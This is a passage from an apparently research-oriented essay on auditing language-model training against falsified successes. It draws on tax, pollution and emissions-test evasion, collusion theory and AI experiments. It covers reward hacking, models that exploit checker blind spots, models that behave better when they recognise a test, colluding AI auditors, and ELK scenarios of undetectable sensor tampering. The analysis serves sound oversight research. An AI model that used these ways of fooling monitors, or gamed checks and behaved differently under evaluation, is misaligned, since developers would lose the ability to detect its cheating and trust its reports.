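Studies of past audits are more relevant. The British finding that only people with errors responded is the closest match, because in most of the training designs an audit that confirms an honest success leaves the reward unchanged. But even a past audit affects people partly through their expectations. In the Brazilian estimates, most of the effect comes from a greater perceived threat, and the laboratory subjects who became less compliant after an ineffective audit had probably learned that the auditors were easy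 to fool. A model whose falsification survives an ordinary audit, however, receives the same reward as it would have without the audit.

The penalties in these studies can't be converted into reward points either. An official in Java had to explain missing money to the neighbours and might lose the next election. Nobody knows how many points of reward would affect a language model as much as that embarrassment affects an official, or whether the comparison makes sense. A developer therefore can't use the Danish and Indonesian studies to choose an audit rate to go with a penalty of −2.5.

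Taxpayers also make far fewer decisions than a model in training. Most file one return a year, so an effect that lasts five years covers about five decisions. The whole British sample has 53,000 returns, about as many as the episodes in just over 100 of the 10,400 steps of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. A taxpayer who gets away with hiding income may become bolder but has to wait a year to try again, while a model can repeat a successful trick at once.

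On the other hand, an audit could achieve more in training than it does among taxpayers. A British auditor who finds an error changes one person's behaviour, but the update after an audit catches a model can affect every later episode, including those that nobody will check. The same number of audits could therefore have a much larger effect than in the field, provided the lesson carries over to other tasks. If the model learns only to avoid the particular trick that failed, the developer may have to catch each new variation separately.

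## When the audit can be deceived: theory

The deterrence condition so far has mostly assumed that an audit recognises every falsified success it examines. Suppose it recognises one only with probability $d$. A falsification then leads to a penalty with probability $pd$ instead of $p$, and its average return is $(1-pd)R - pdL$. Falsifying stops paying when

$$p\,d \ \geq\ \frac{R}{R+L}$$

A developer can make up for missed falsifications by auditing more often, but only until every episode is audited. If the probability $d$ that an audit catches a falsification is below $R/(R+L)$, no audit rate is high enough to remove the incentive to falsify. With a penalty of $L = 3R$, the threshold is 25%, so audits that catch 20% of falsifications are inadequate even if the developer audits every episode. A falsified success then earns an average of $0.8R - 0.2\times 3R = 0.2R$ more than an honest failure.

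A heavier penalty lowers the threshold. If the developer audits everything, a penalty of $4R$ is enough to deter falsification when the detection probability is 20%, and $9R$ is enough when it is 10%. But GRPO's normalisation caps the effect of a penalty, so increasing it may not help. When a falsified success is the only pass in its group, the normalised loss from being caught is no larger than the gain from escaping. An audit that catches fewer than half of these falsifications therefore cannot deter them at any audit rate.

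The detection probability can also fall as the model improves. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, cites an automatic verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers at first but only 17% when the answers came from a stronger model. If a developer audited every episode with such a verifier, the penalty needed to remove the gain from falsifying would rise from about $0.5R$ to $4.9R$.

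### Honest work that fails the audit

Heavy penalties become harder to use when audits also fail honest work. If an audit wrongly fails a share $e$ of the honest successes it examines, an honest success earns $R - pe(R+L)$ on average. At the break-even point for falsifying, $p(R+L)$ equals $R/d$, so this becomes

$$R\left(1-\frac{e}{d}\right)$$

When $d$ is 90% and $e$ is 5%, real work loses about 6% of its reward, and the loss rises to a quarter if $d$ falls to 20%. The developer can't avoid this loss by making audits rarer and penalties heavier, because it depends only on the ratio $e/d$.

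False accusations also limit how large the penalty can be. Suppose the developer audits everything, with $d$ at 20% and $e$ at 5%. The penalty must be at least $4R$ to deter falsifying, but it must stay below $19R$, because at that point an honest success earns no more on average than an honest failure. The gap between these limits narrows as $d$ and $e$ approach each other, and it closes when the audit fails honest and falsified successes equally often.

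One result for random errors is more reassuring. In a simple model of training, Rad and colleagues showed that a noisy verifier still teaches the right behaviour if it is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one, according to *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026). For an audit, this means $d$ must exceed $e$. An honest success then earns $p(d-e)(R+L)$ more than a falsified one, which favours honesty on problems the model can solve honestly. On a problem it can't solve, the alternative to falsifying is failure, so the stricter deterrence condition applies.

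Wrongful failures may also fall mainly on the problems that matter most. *Checking the Checkers* cites a case where they affected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest. If an audit with $d$ at 80% made errors at these rates, a real solution to one of the hardest problems would keep less than 40% of its reward at the break-even point.

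### Independent errors and shared blind spots

A tired engineer may miss a falsification that a colleague would catch, but both will miss it if neither can read the programming language. The first kind of error is independent from one audit to the next, while the second is a shared blind spot. Either could produce a detection probability of 20%, but repeating the audit helps much more when the errors are independent. The table assumes that an episode fails if any of its audits fails it, except in the last row. The last column assumes that wrongful failures are independent.

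| Audits per episode | Falsifications caught, independent errors | Falsifications caught, shared blind spot | Honest successes wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 36% | 20% | 10% |
| 10 | 89% | 20% | 40% |
| 10, with two failing verdicts required | 62% | 20% | 9% |

When errors are independent, a second audit is enough to pass the 25% threshold for a penalty of $3R$. Running ten audits and requiring two failing verdicts also reduces the share of reward that honest work loses at break-even from 25% to 14%. When the audits share a blind spot, the extra ones find nothing new. Moya and colleagues' argument about the training record makes the same point about the routine measurement. Their argument covers a monitor that repeatedly queries the same verifier and chooses each query based on earlier answers.

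Agreement between auditors is therefore poor evidence that they are right. Two auditors with the same blind spot agree on every falsified success. Two independent auditors who each catch 20% of falsified successes agree on only 68% of them, but are more useful as a pair.

Training widens this difference because the model can learn to produce whatever the auditors miss. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that the kind of error matters more than how often the verifier errs. Random errors mostly slow learning, but errors the model can learn to trigger make training stall or collapse.

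### Fewer failed audits, as much cheating

Suppose a model knows two tricks. An audit catches the first 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, and the penalty is $3R$. The average returns are

$$\text{first trick: } R(1-3.6p), \qquad \text{second trick: } R(1-0.4p)$$

The first stops paying at an audit rate of 28%. The second still earns $0.6R$ if the developer audits everything.

Of every 1,000 claimed successes, 180 use the first trick, 20 use the second and 800 are honest. At an audit rate of 10%, the developer checks 100 claims and about 16 fail. Alarmed, the developer raises the audit rate to 50%. The first trick now loses $0.8R$ on average while the second earns $0.8R$, and training eventually moves all 200 falsifications to the second. The developer now checks 500 claims and 10 fail, so the failure rate has dropped from about 16% to 2%, although one claim in five is still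 false.

Correcting for missed falsifications doesn't help if the correction is out of date. At the start, the audit caught 82% of all falsifications. A developer who still relies on that figure would estimate that 2.4% of claims are false.

More audits of the same kind would only strengthen the preference for the second trick. A different audit would help. If the developer can find one with the opposite strengths, and gives each audit a random quarter of the claims, both tricks have the same chance of detection:

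$$0.25\times 0.9 + 0.25\times 0.1 = 25\%$$

This is the break-even point for a penalty of $3R$, so auditing slightly more than half the claims would make both tricks unprofitable.

A model can switch only to tricks it at least occasionally produces, and learning to avoid one trick may make it avoid similar ones. How often it switches is an empirical question, and the falling failure rate isn't enough to answer it.

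### Auditors who gain by staying silent

Auditors may also overlook falsifications on purpose. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) analyses an owner who hires a supervisor to watch a worker. In one example, the worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faults. If the owner can see every payment among the three, the owner can easily get honest reports by paying the engineer a fixed wage, which leaves the engineer no reason to lie. The owner then makes the worker's pay depend on the report.

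This fails if the worker can secretly reward the engineer for hiding faults, since hiding them raises the worker's pay and the two can share the gain. In the example, the owner then learns nothing from the reports, however much the engineer earns, and would do better without an engineer. The engineer is useful again if the owner later sees another sign of quality and can tie the engineer's pay to it.

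Tirole expected most secret rewards to be favours rather than money. He argued that long relationships make such favours easier to exchange, which may explain why organisations rotate civil servants and hire outside consultants. In an AI company, the people who audit a model may work every day with a team whose reputation depends on the model's scores. Two AI systems that take turns as solver and auditor could also, in principle, exchange lenient audits.

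The supervisor can also accept payment for not looking. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this agreement, which leaves no false report to find, from an agreement to misreport what the supervisor found.

In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2017) propose making bribes harder to negotiate. Suppose an offender gains \$5,000 from a crime and would lose \$10,000 if the monitor reported it. The monitor receives extra pay but loses it if the employer discovers a false report, which happens 25% of the time. If the extra pay is \$20,000, lying costs the monitor \$5,000 on average, so the monitor won't accept a smaller bribe. A \$5,000 bribe would use up the offender's whole gain, so the crime is no longer profitable. If all monitors receive the same extra pay, the employer must offer each of them at least \$20,000 to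 deter the crime.

Now suppose the employer secretly gives half the monitors \$20,000 and the other half nothing. Every monitor will accept a \$5,000 bribe, but paying it leaves the offender no profit. A token bribe will satisfy only the half with no extra pay, so the offender has a 50% chance of losing \$10,000, which again cancels the gain. This deters the crime at half the cost. With the best mixture of pay levels, the average payment falls to about \$6,100.

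Random pay works because the offender does not know how much the monitor stands to lose. It can backfire if monitors already differ in how much they dislike taking bribes. Ortner and Chassang prove that random pay helps when, over the relevant range, weak scruples are more common than strong ones. When strong scruples are more common, equal pay deters more crime for the same budget.

They also show that an employer can't tell from the number of reported crimes which pay scheme works better. A new scheme can change both how many people offend and how many monitors report them, so reports may fall while crime rises. Reports from a single scheme with several levels of pay are more informative. The employer can use how often monitors at each level report crime to calculate how many reports a different mixture of the same levels, with the same average pay, would bring if offenders behaved as they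 do now. If that number is higher than the current one, a small move towards the new mixture will reduce crime.

### Where the checking has to stop

Both theories need someone to check the auditor. In a 1993 paper, Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée considered a company with an internal auditor who might collude with the manager, and an external auditor who costs more but does not collude. However, the external auditor may need checking too.

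Workload is not the main difficulty, because each layer can be much smaller than the one below. If auditors check 25,000 episodes, a second layer could recheck 10% of their verdicts and a third could recheck 10% of those, for a total of 2,750 extra checks. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) describes a scheme of this kind by Luca de Alfaro and colleagues for students who grade each other's work. The scheme arranges the students in a tree. Teaching staff check the graders at the top, and each lower layer is judged against the layer above. Honest grading at the top then makes honesty the best choice in the next layer, and so on down.

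The chain of auditors has to end with someone who needs no further incentive and can see what the lower layers miss. Extra layers deal with laziness and bribery, but they don't correct a blind spot that all the auditors share.

One way to end the chain is to test the verifier on cases whose answers the tester knows by construction. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewrites a correct answer without changing its meaning, for example from ½ to 0.5. A verifier that rejects the new version is definitely wrong, and so is one that accepts a rewrite that changes the meaning. No person has to judge the individual cases, so the method could check 307,420 verdicts from four verifiers. However, it measures detection only for the errors that the tester thought to construct, and a model in training may find others.

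### When a perfect audit teaches the auditor less

Developers can also try to prevent tampering rather than detect it. *Organizing Data Analytics* (Alonso and Câmara, 2023) compares the two approaches in a company where a manager wants an executive to adopt an innovation. The manager designs a test, runs it and reports the result. Prevention, such as restricting access to the data, makes a false report harder to produce. Detection is an audit that reveals the true result with some probability.

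The executive would want a perfect audit if the test were fixed, but the manager can respond to a perfect audit by choosing a lenient test. Suppose the innovation has a 25% chance of being good, and the executive will adopt it only if that chance is at least 75%. The manager does best with a test that passes every good innovation and one in nine bad ones. A pass then raises the chance that the innovation is good to exactly 75%, so the executive adopts it. The report is truthful, but the executive is no better off than without a test.

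If some tampering might go undetected, the executive has reason to doubt a pass that no audit has confirmed, so the manager must offer a stricter test to be convincing. In the best arrangement for this example, an internal audit silently corrects eight out of nine false reports, and an external audit reveals the true result 80% of the time. The manager then chooses a test that makes no errors, and the executive gets 80% of the benefit of knowing the truth. This works only if the executive doesn't learn what the internal audit found and doesn't make the external audit perfect after seeing the test.

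This argument for imperfect audits holds only when the audited party chooses the evidence. It could apply to an AI agent that designs the experiments by which a developer judges its work. Alonso and Câmara also find that having someone else design the test helps, even someone with the same bias as the manager, because a designer who does not bear the cost of tampering is willing to choose a more informative test.

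### Paying evaluators to agree

When trusted checks are scarce, a developer might check a few evaluations and reward evaluators for agreeing with each other on the rest. Gao and colleagues found that rewarding agreement can make matters worse, because evaluators can agree without doing the work. Students grading essays, for example, can all base their grades on length or formatting.

Suppose each essay is either good or bad. A careful grader is right 80% of the time, at an effort worth 0.1 points, while a lazy grader goes by the formatting, which is unrelated to quality. A grader earns 1 point for matching a trusted grade when there is a check. If unchecked grades earn a fixed amount, careful work pays when

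$$0.8p - 0.1 \geq 0.5p$$

so the teacher needs to check a third of the grades.

Now suppose an unchecked grade earns 1 point if it matches another student's. Lazy graders always match each other. Careful graders match only 68% of the time, because they sometimes make different mistakes. For careful grading by everyone to pay better than lazy grading by everyone, the teacher needs

$$0.8p + 0.68(1-p) - 0.1 \ \geq\ 0.5p + (1-p)$$

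which requires checking about 68% of the grades. The agreement reward has doubled the number of checks. Eliminating the lazy outcome altogether would take 75%, since a student who starts grading carefully while the others don't will match them only half the time.

Gao and colleagues prove that adding an agreement reward never lowers the required rate of checks if evaluators would still earn more by coordinating on the superficial signal when there are no checks and effort costs nothing. They show that this holds for every scheme of the general type they studied, under fairly natural conditions.

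Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable view in *Spot Check Equivalence*. They measured an agreement scheme by the share of tasks an employer would have to check to motivate evaluators equally well. In simulations with 50 evaluators and 500 tasks, two simple agreement schemes did better than checking 60% of tasks when evaluators were already making a moderate effort. The schemes were much less effective when effort was low, because they were comparing evaluators' answers with noise.

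The two papers disagree mainly about what lazy evaluators do. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, laziness adds independent random errors, so agreement is a sign of work. Gao and colleagues assume that lazy evaluators all see the same superficial signal, in which case agreement may be a sign of laziness. Xu and colleagues point out that this assumption gives agreement schemes an equivalence of zero from the start. Xu and colleagues also let the employer rank evaluators and adjust the payments, while Gao and colleagues hold the payments fixed.

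Xu and colleagues accept that the criticism is serious where superficial signals exist. They give the example of people judging a language model's answers, who can more easily notice that an answer sounds authoritative than find out whether it is true. AI evaluators with similar training may well share such a signal, and a developer who rewards them for agreeing could strengthen a shared blind spot.

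### Tampering that no further test reveals

In the worst case, $d$ is zero for every audit that anyone could carry out. Christiano examines this case in the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*. ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, including whether it has tampered with the sensors that people rely on. The system may instead learn to report what a person would conclude from the sensors.

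The proposals rest on the hope that some other sensor or experiment would show that something was wrong, and that hidden tampering resembles visible tampering closely enough for people to recognise it. Christiano looks for possible situations in which each proposal would fail, but does not claim that these situations are likely.

The simplest proposal is to keep some sensors out of the system's training and show their readings to the human judge. But a capable system might find these sensors, or guess where they are from the developer's past choices. It could then predict what the judge would conclude from all the readings.

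A developer could instead train a model to predict what any sensor would show, given a description of it, and ask about many sensors that don't exist. But all the training examples would come from real sensors. If the model knows a sensor doesn't exist, it may treat the description as a sign that something odd has happened to the data, and its prediction could be meaningless. Even accurate predictions might not help. Christiano imagines an army of tiny machines that take apart the objects in a room and replace them with imitations. If someone broke an egg to test it, the machines could produce the sound of the shell and make a yolk in time.

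A developer could also ask a second AI system to design an experiment that exposes the tampering. But the first system may have tampered with the equipment that carries out the experiment or the instruments that record the result. The experiment might also create the evidence of tampering that it claims to reveal. The developer could try to distinguish real evidence from fabricated evidence by assuming that exposing old tampering takes fewer steps than faking new tampering. In Christiano's counterexample, a system that spends $10N+100$ steps on tampering leaves a deception that takes $N$ steps to expose. A 200-step deception takes only 10 steps to expose. A 3,100-step deception takes 300, which is more than it takes to create a simple deception from nothing, so the most thoroughly falsified situation would look the most trustworthy.

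The last proposal is that people could learn to recognise hidden tampering by its first steps, if some clumsier, visible kind of tampering begins the same way. In Christiano's counterexample, a system first installs a device that will cut the system's power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Changing any one of those actions cuts the power and prevents the tampering, so there is no visible version to compare with the hidden one.

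These examples work only if the human overseer notices nothing suspicious while the system carries out its plan. An overseer who recognised that the system was building the tiny machines would not need to test the egg.

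## Evidence on auditors that were fooled

Christiano's tiny machines are an extreme case. Most auditors miss cheating for more ordinary reasons, such as not being told to ask about foreign bank accounts. To measure how much an auditor misses, researchers need information the auditor didn't use. They have had such information in a few studies of taxes, pollution and AI training.

### What random tax audits missed

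The IRS audits a random sample of taxpayers to estimate how much income goes unreported. For the tax years 2006 to 2013, the sample contained 105,167 people, including 12,003 from the top 1% of incomes. Examiners found that people had failed to report 4.0% of their true income. The share was 4–5% through most of the income distribution but only 0.6% among the richest 0.01%, who would be the most honest group if examiners had found all the unreported income.

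*Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) argues that examiners in random audits missed much of what the richest were hiding. Some of the evidence comes from people who later disclosed offshore accounts. Tens of thousands did so after the American government began in 2008 to pursue foreign banks that sheltered undeclared money. In earlier random audits, examiners had checked the foreign-account reporting of 98 people who later joined the government's disclosure programme, and had flagged fewer than five of them.

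If all 98 were hiding accounts at the time, the detection probability was about 4% at most. An authority that audited everyone would then need a penalty of about 24 times the gain to make hiding money abroad unprofitable. The true probability may have been somewhat higher, because the sample is small and anyone whom an audit exposed had nothing left to disclose later.

The examiners also rarely examined partnerships and S corporations, which are private businesses whose owners pay the tax on the profits. As a result, up to half of the taxable income of people with the very highest incomes was not fully examined. When the IRS ran a small programme of random audits on S corporations themselves, it found that they under-reported about 20% of their net income, five times the rate that audits of individuals had detected in such businesses.

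Each year, targeted audits covered about 17% of the richest 0.01% and recommended \$967 million in extra tax. Even if everyone else in that group paid in full, the group evaded at least 1.2% of the tax it owed. The estimate from the random audits was below 0.05%, although those audits should have captured evasion by the whole group.

Researchers agree that detected evasion drops at the top. According to Guyton and colleagues, DeBacker and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2020. Researchers disagree about whether rich people comply more or hide better, and about how much evasion to add to what the audits detected. The official IRS estimates already correct for some examiners finding more evasion than others, which raises estimated unreported income from 4% of true income to 11%. But comparing examiners can't reveal a kind of evasion that none of them looks for.

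In the uncorrected random audit data, the top 1% account for 11.4% of unreported income. Guyton and colleagues added estimates of offshore and business evasion under three sets of assumptions, which raised that share by between 9 and 33 percentage points, although total unreported income grew by only 11–29%. The wide range suggests how hard it is to estimate what an audit missed. An earlier version, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2021), estimated that sophisticated evasion increased the top 1%'s unreported income by 50%, but that figure measures a different quantity and isn't directly comparable with the newer ones.

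To explain why evasion might be harder to detect among the rich, Guyton and colleagues extend Allingham and Sandmo's model by letting taxpayers pay a fixed cost, such as the price of setting up a shell company, to reduce the chance of detection. The cost is worth paying only for people with a lot to hide. It is also more attractive to people who expect an audit, and the IRS audits the rich more often. These data are consistent with the theory of deterrence, in which the reward for fooling an auditor, $p(R+L)$, rises with the audit rate.

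Guyton and colleagues stress that the procedures of the time were at fault, not random selection. Since 2014, the IRS has collected third-party reports on Americans' foreign accounts, so examiners today have information that examiners in 2007 lacked.

### Auditors who worked for the factories

Unlike the IRS examiners, who had no obvious reason to overlook an offshore account, pollution auditors in Gujarat had a reason to be lenient, because the factories they inspected chose and paid them. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, less than it typically cost to collect the samples and test them in a laboratory, so some auditors were probably reporting readings they had never taken.

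Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed these arrangements in an experiment with 473 plants, a separate study from the one on random inspections in the same state. About half of the plants kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
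- They paid auditors from a central fund at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, without notice and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they linked pay to accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

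Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, so they didn't look suspiciously low. The changes reduced false reports of compliance by 80%, or 23 percentage points, to roughly 6%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully where the new terms applied, so they were evidently able to measure pollution accurately. Their earlier reports were false because accuracy brought them no benefit and could lose them a client.

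A survey about six months after the last audits found that emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants with the new auditors. The reductions were largest at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every plant in the treatment group received all of them. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think that the changes depend on each other. Repeating auditors' readings does little if a reputation for leniency still wins them clients. Randomly assigning auditors to plants does little if the fee is too low to pay for measurements, and plants can undermine higher fees with bribes if nobody checks the auditors. The researchers also have some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy improved results further in the second year, but that evidence doesn't come from a randomized comparison.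 An AI developer who rechecks 20% of auditors' verdicts and changes nothing else therefore can't expect the same result.

### Tests that announce themselves

Even an honest auditor in Gujarat could get a misleading reading. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its filters or run its boilers gently for the day. The repeat readings were unannounced, so they were harder to prepare for.

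Volkswagen automated this kind of preparation. Regulators tested new cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a standard pattern of speeds. Software in the company's diesel cars detected the test and turned the exhaust controls fully on, then turned them down when the car was on the road. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads, where two Volkswagens emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides. The company admitted the deception in September 2015.

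Measuring a car's emissions on the road is laborious, and the results depend on traffic, hills and weather. The official test was the same every time, which avoided these problems but also made it easy for software to recognise. Repeating that test on more cars would have produced more falsely low readings.

### Imperfect monitors in a training run

The experiments with limited audits used verifiers that were almost always right. Wong and colleagues instead varied the quality of the check, in the LeetCode environment where a model can write its own tests. Their monitors examined every answer, a 100% audit rate, so only the monitors' errors differed.

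When a monitor flagged an answer, the training program either penalized it or excluded it from the update, depending on the run. The monitors were a perfect check, the same check with artificial errors, a probe that reads the model's internal activity, and another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as judge. Without a monitor, the trained model falsified about 79% of its answers to new problems.

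| Monitor | Accuracy | With a penalty | With screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect check | 100% | About 0% falsified | 0.9% falsified |
| Perfect check with added errors | 90% | 15% on average, because one run failed | Weaker than the penalty |
| Probe | About 80% during training | 0% falsified | One run failed |
| Model judge | About 50% during training | Still gave protection | Two of three runs failed |

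The judge was wrong half the time, but many of its mistakes were false alarms, and it caught 85–95% of the falsified answers. As deterrence theory predicts for such a monitor, its penalties suppressed falsification, but the model learned to program less well than it did with the perfect check or the probe.

Across the runs, more accurate monitors were associated with better programming, but Wong and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between accuracy and falsification. Because most runs either stayed clean or jumped to 40–60% falsified answers, a few runs can't show whether 80% accuracy is safer than 90%. The probe's apparent advantage over a more accurate monitor depends on a single failed run, though Wong and colleagues suggest the probe may also detect early signs of falsification.

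The failed run at 90% accuracy shows the risk of relying on averages. Around step 50, a few falsified answers got past the monitor and earned their full reward, and falsification became more common. If the added errors affected falsified answers as often as others, any penalty above a ninth of the gain should have been enough to deter it.

Even with perfect verdicts, screening removed falsified answers but left correct answers that defined their own tests. The model defined its own tests more and more often, until falsified answers became slightly more common too. A penalty discouraged this behavior. At equal accuracy, however, screening interfered a little less with learning to program, because a false alarm removed only one example.

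Optimising against a monitor can also teach a model to evade it. In the runs where falsification emerged, monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points over training, while in the other runs it changed little. Wong and colleagues consider the runs too few to establish that evasion caused the drop.

### Errors that follow a pattern

People who judge a model's answers can also become less reliable as the model learns what they approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained language models on rewards that reflected human approval. The models got better at persuading people without getting better at the tasks, and evaluators with only a few minutes per answer accepted wrong answers more often than they had before the training. Those models are now old, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current ones.

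More recent work has studied which errors have this effect by building them into the checker deliberately. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. They then compared random errors with errors that followed a rule:

| Error in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
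|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

Wrongful rejections were mostly harmless because the models could learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese, and the other kept answering in English but added repetitive words that interfered with the language detector. Both still learned arithmetic, but more slowly.

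Accepting wrong answers was more serious. By about step 50, a checker that accepted near misses was passing almost every wrong answer. All the attempts at a problem then earned the same reward, so learning stalled.

The two trigger words had different effects because the model behaved differently after each one. A model that began with "Certainly!" could still do the sum properly. With "python", the reward reinforced writing something that looked like a program and then making up its output, which prevented the model from calculating. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, it gave about −33.05.

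Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call conditional advantage. Let $S_t$ be the set of answers that contain a trigger $t$, and let $A^*$ be the advantage each answer would have under a perfect checker. Then

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y)$$

A negative value means that answers with the trigger tend to be worse than the model's other answers. Triggers that were common at the start led to collapse if their value was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with negative values tended to disappear before they did any harm.

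A checker's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to the damage it will do. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses the checker accepted by allowing only those on one side of the right answer. The new checker made fewer errors at first but led to worse results, probably because it rewarded the model for consistently erring in that direction. Rad and colleagues' reassuring result about random errors may also not hold throughout training, because a checker can meet their condition at the start and fail it by step 50.

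*Checking the Checkers* reports that even random errors lower the final result when training has a fixed budget and a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The size of the effect varies greatly between models. The review found no training studies of agentic verifiers, which investigate an answer by taking actions. An engineer's audit is probably more like an agentic verifier than like a search for the word "python".

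Egashira and colleagues also tested something close to an audit. In some runs, they replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. For errors that caused a plateau, using the perfect checker on one step in ten mostly restored learning. For errors that caused a collapse, using it on one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took one step in two.

According to the deterrence condition, a 10% audit with no extra penalty should be far too little. It worked for the milder errors because the model could use the trigger and still do the sum properly in the same answer. Once every answer contained the trigger, the faulty checker rewarded all of them equally, so nearly all of the training signal came from the perfectly checked steps. The trigger usually remained, and the faulty checker ended up accepting every wrong answer, so a developer who relied on that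 checker alone would measure the model's accuracy as 100%.

### Models that consider whether they are being tested

Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognise a test, but current language models can do something similar without being programmed to. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports results from tests of models before their release. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

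A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it would anywhere else. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 come closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge with access to readings of the model's internal activity concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The figures for three recent Claude models were between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that information, nobody can correct the audit results for the change.

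In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and the model cheated in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, cheating fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The result comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, an evaluator who relied on openly labelled tests would underestimate Fable 5.2's cheating on this task by a factor of nearly five.

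Developers can avoid part of this problem by choosing which episodes to audit after the episodes have ended. In an evaluation, the model can notice signs that it is being tested and change its behaviour. In a random audit of training, nothing distinguishes the audited episodes until they are drawn, so a model can't save its good behaviour for them. On the task above, random audits of 100 unlabelled attempts would examine about 34 that involved cheating.

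Waiting until episodes end to choose which ones to audit doesn't help if the model can tell training from real use, because every audited episode then comes from training, where the model behaves well. It also doesn't help if the episode leaves no reliable evidence. Olken's engineers could dig up an Indonesian road after the builders had left and measure the gravel in it, but nobody can collect the smoke that a factory in Gujarat released last month. AI training can leave lasting evidence, as the road did, because a developer can record everything an agent does, provided the agent can't alter the record.

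The auditor also has to look at the right part of that record. Fable 5.2 appeared to cheat in almost none of peralice's other test environments. The automatic graders flagged a few attempts, but the model's explanations were so plausible that the graders seemed to be at fault. A closer look showed that the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the differences mattered. A late draw would have been as likely to select these episodes as any others, but an auditor who read only the explanations would have passed them.

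The UK's AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor can miss cases. To estimate how many it misses, AISI tested the monitor on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. This is better than assuming that the monitor catches everything, but it can't measure how often the monitor misses forms of cheating that people also fail to recognise.

### Incentives, blind spots and predictable tests

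In Gujarat the failure clearly came largely from incentives, because the same audit firms reported more truthfully when their terms changed. This is the best-supported diagnosis of the human cases, since the researchers assigned the new terms at random. The IRS examiners' procedures didn't cover the inside of a partnership, so paying them for accuracy would have achieved little. The laboratory test accurately measured the Volkswagen being tested, but the company knew what the test would look like.

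Auditing more often in the same way would have solved none of these problems. Of the failures in this section, only random errors do less harm when the auditor repeats the same check, and these did the least damage in Egashira and colleagues' training runs.

The experiments on trained models mostly concern blind spots, because the researchers used automatic checkers that weren't rewarded for leniency. An exception is Agarwal and colleagues' auditor, which almost stopped testing programs because its rewards made silence the safe choice. The evidence on predictability is the newest and weakest, and only a single tentative experiment measured how a label changes a model's cheating.

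The human cases also have a selection problem. They are known because somebody happened to have better information, such as a list of people who had confessed or a car full of instruments. Auditors who were fooled just as badly but whom nobody checked in another way don't appear in any study.

A developer who suspects that audits are missing problems can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. If the same auditors find more problems when their pay or their manager no longer depends on the model's success, their incentives were the cause. If a different method finds more in the same episodes, the old method had a blind spot. If the same method finds more in unlabelled episodes than in labelled tests of the same task, the model was probably recognising the tests.
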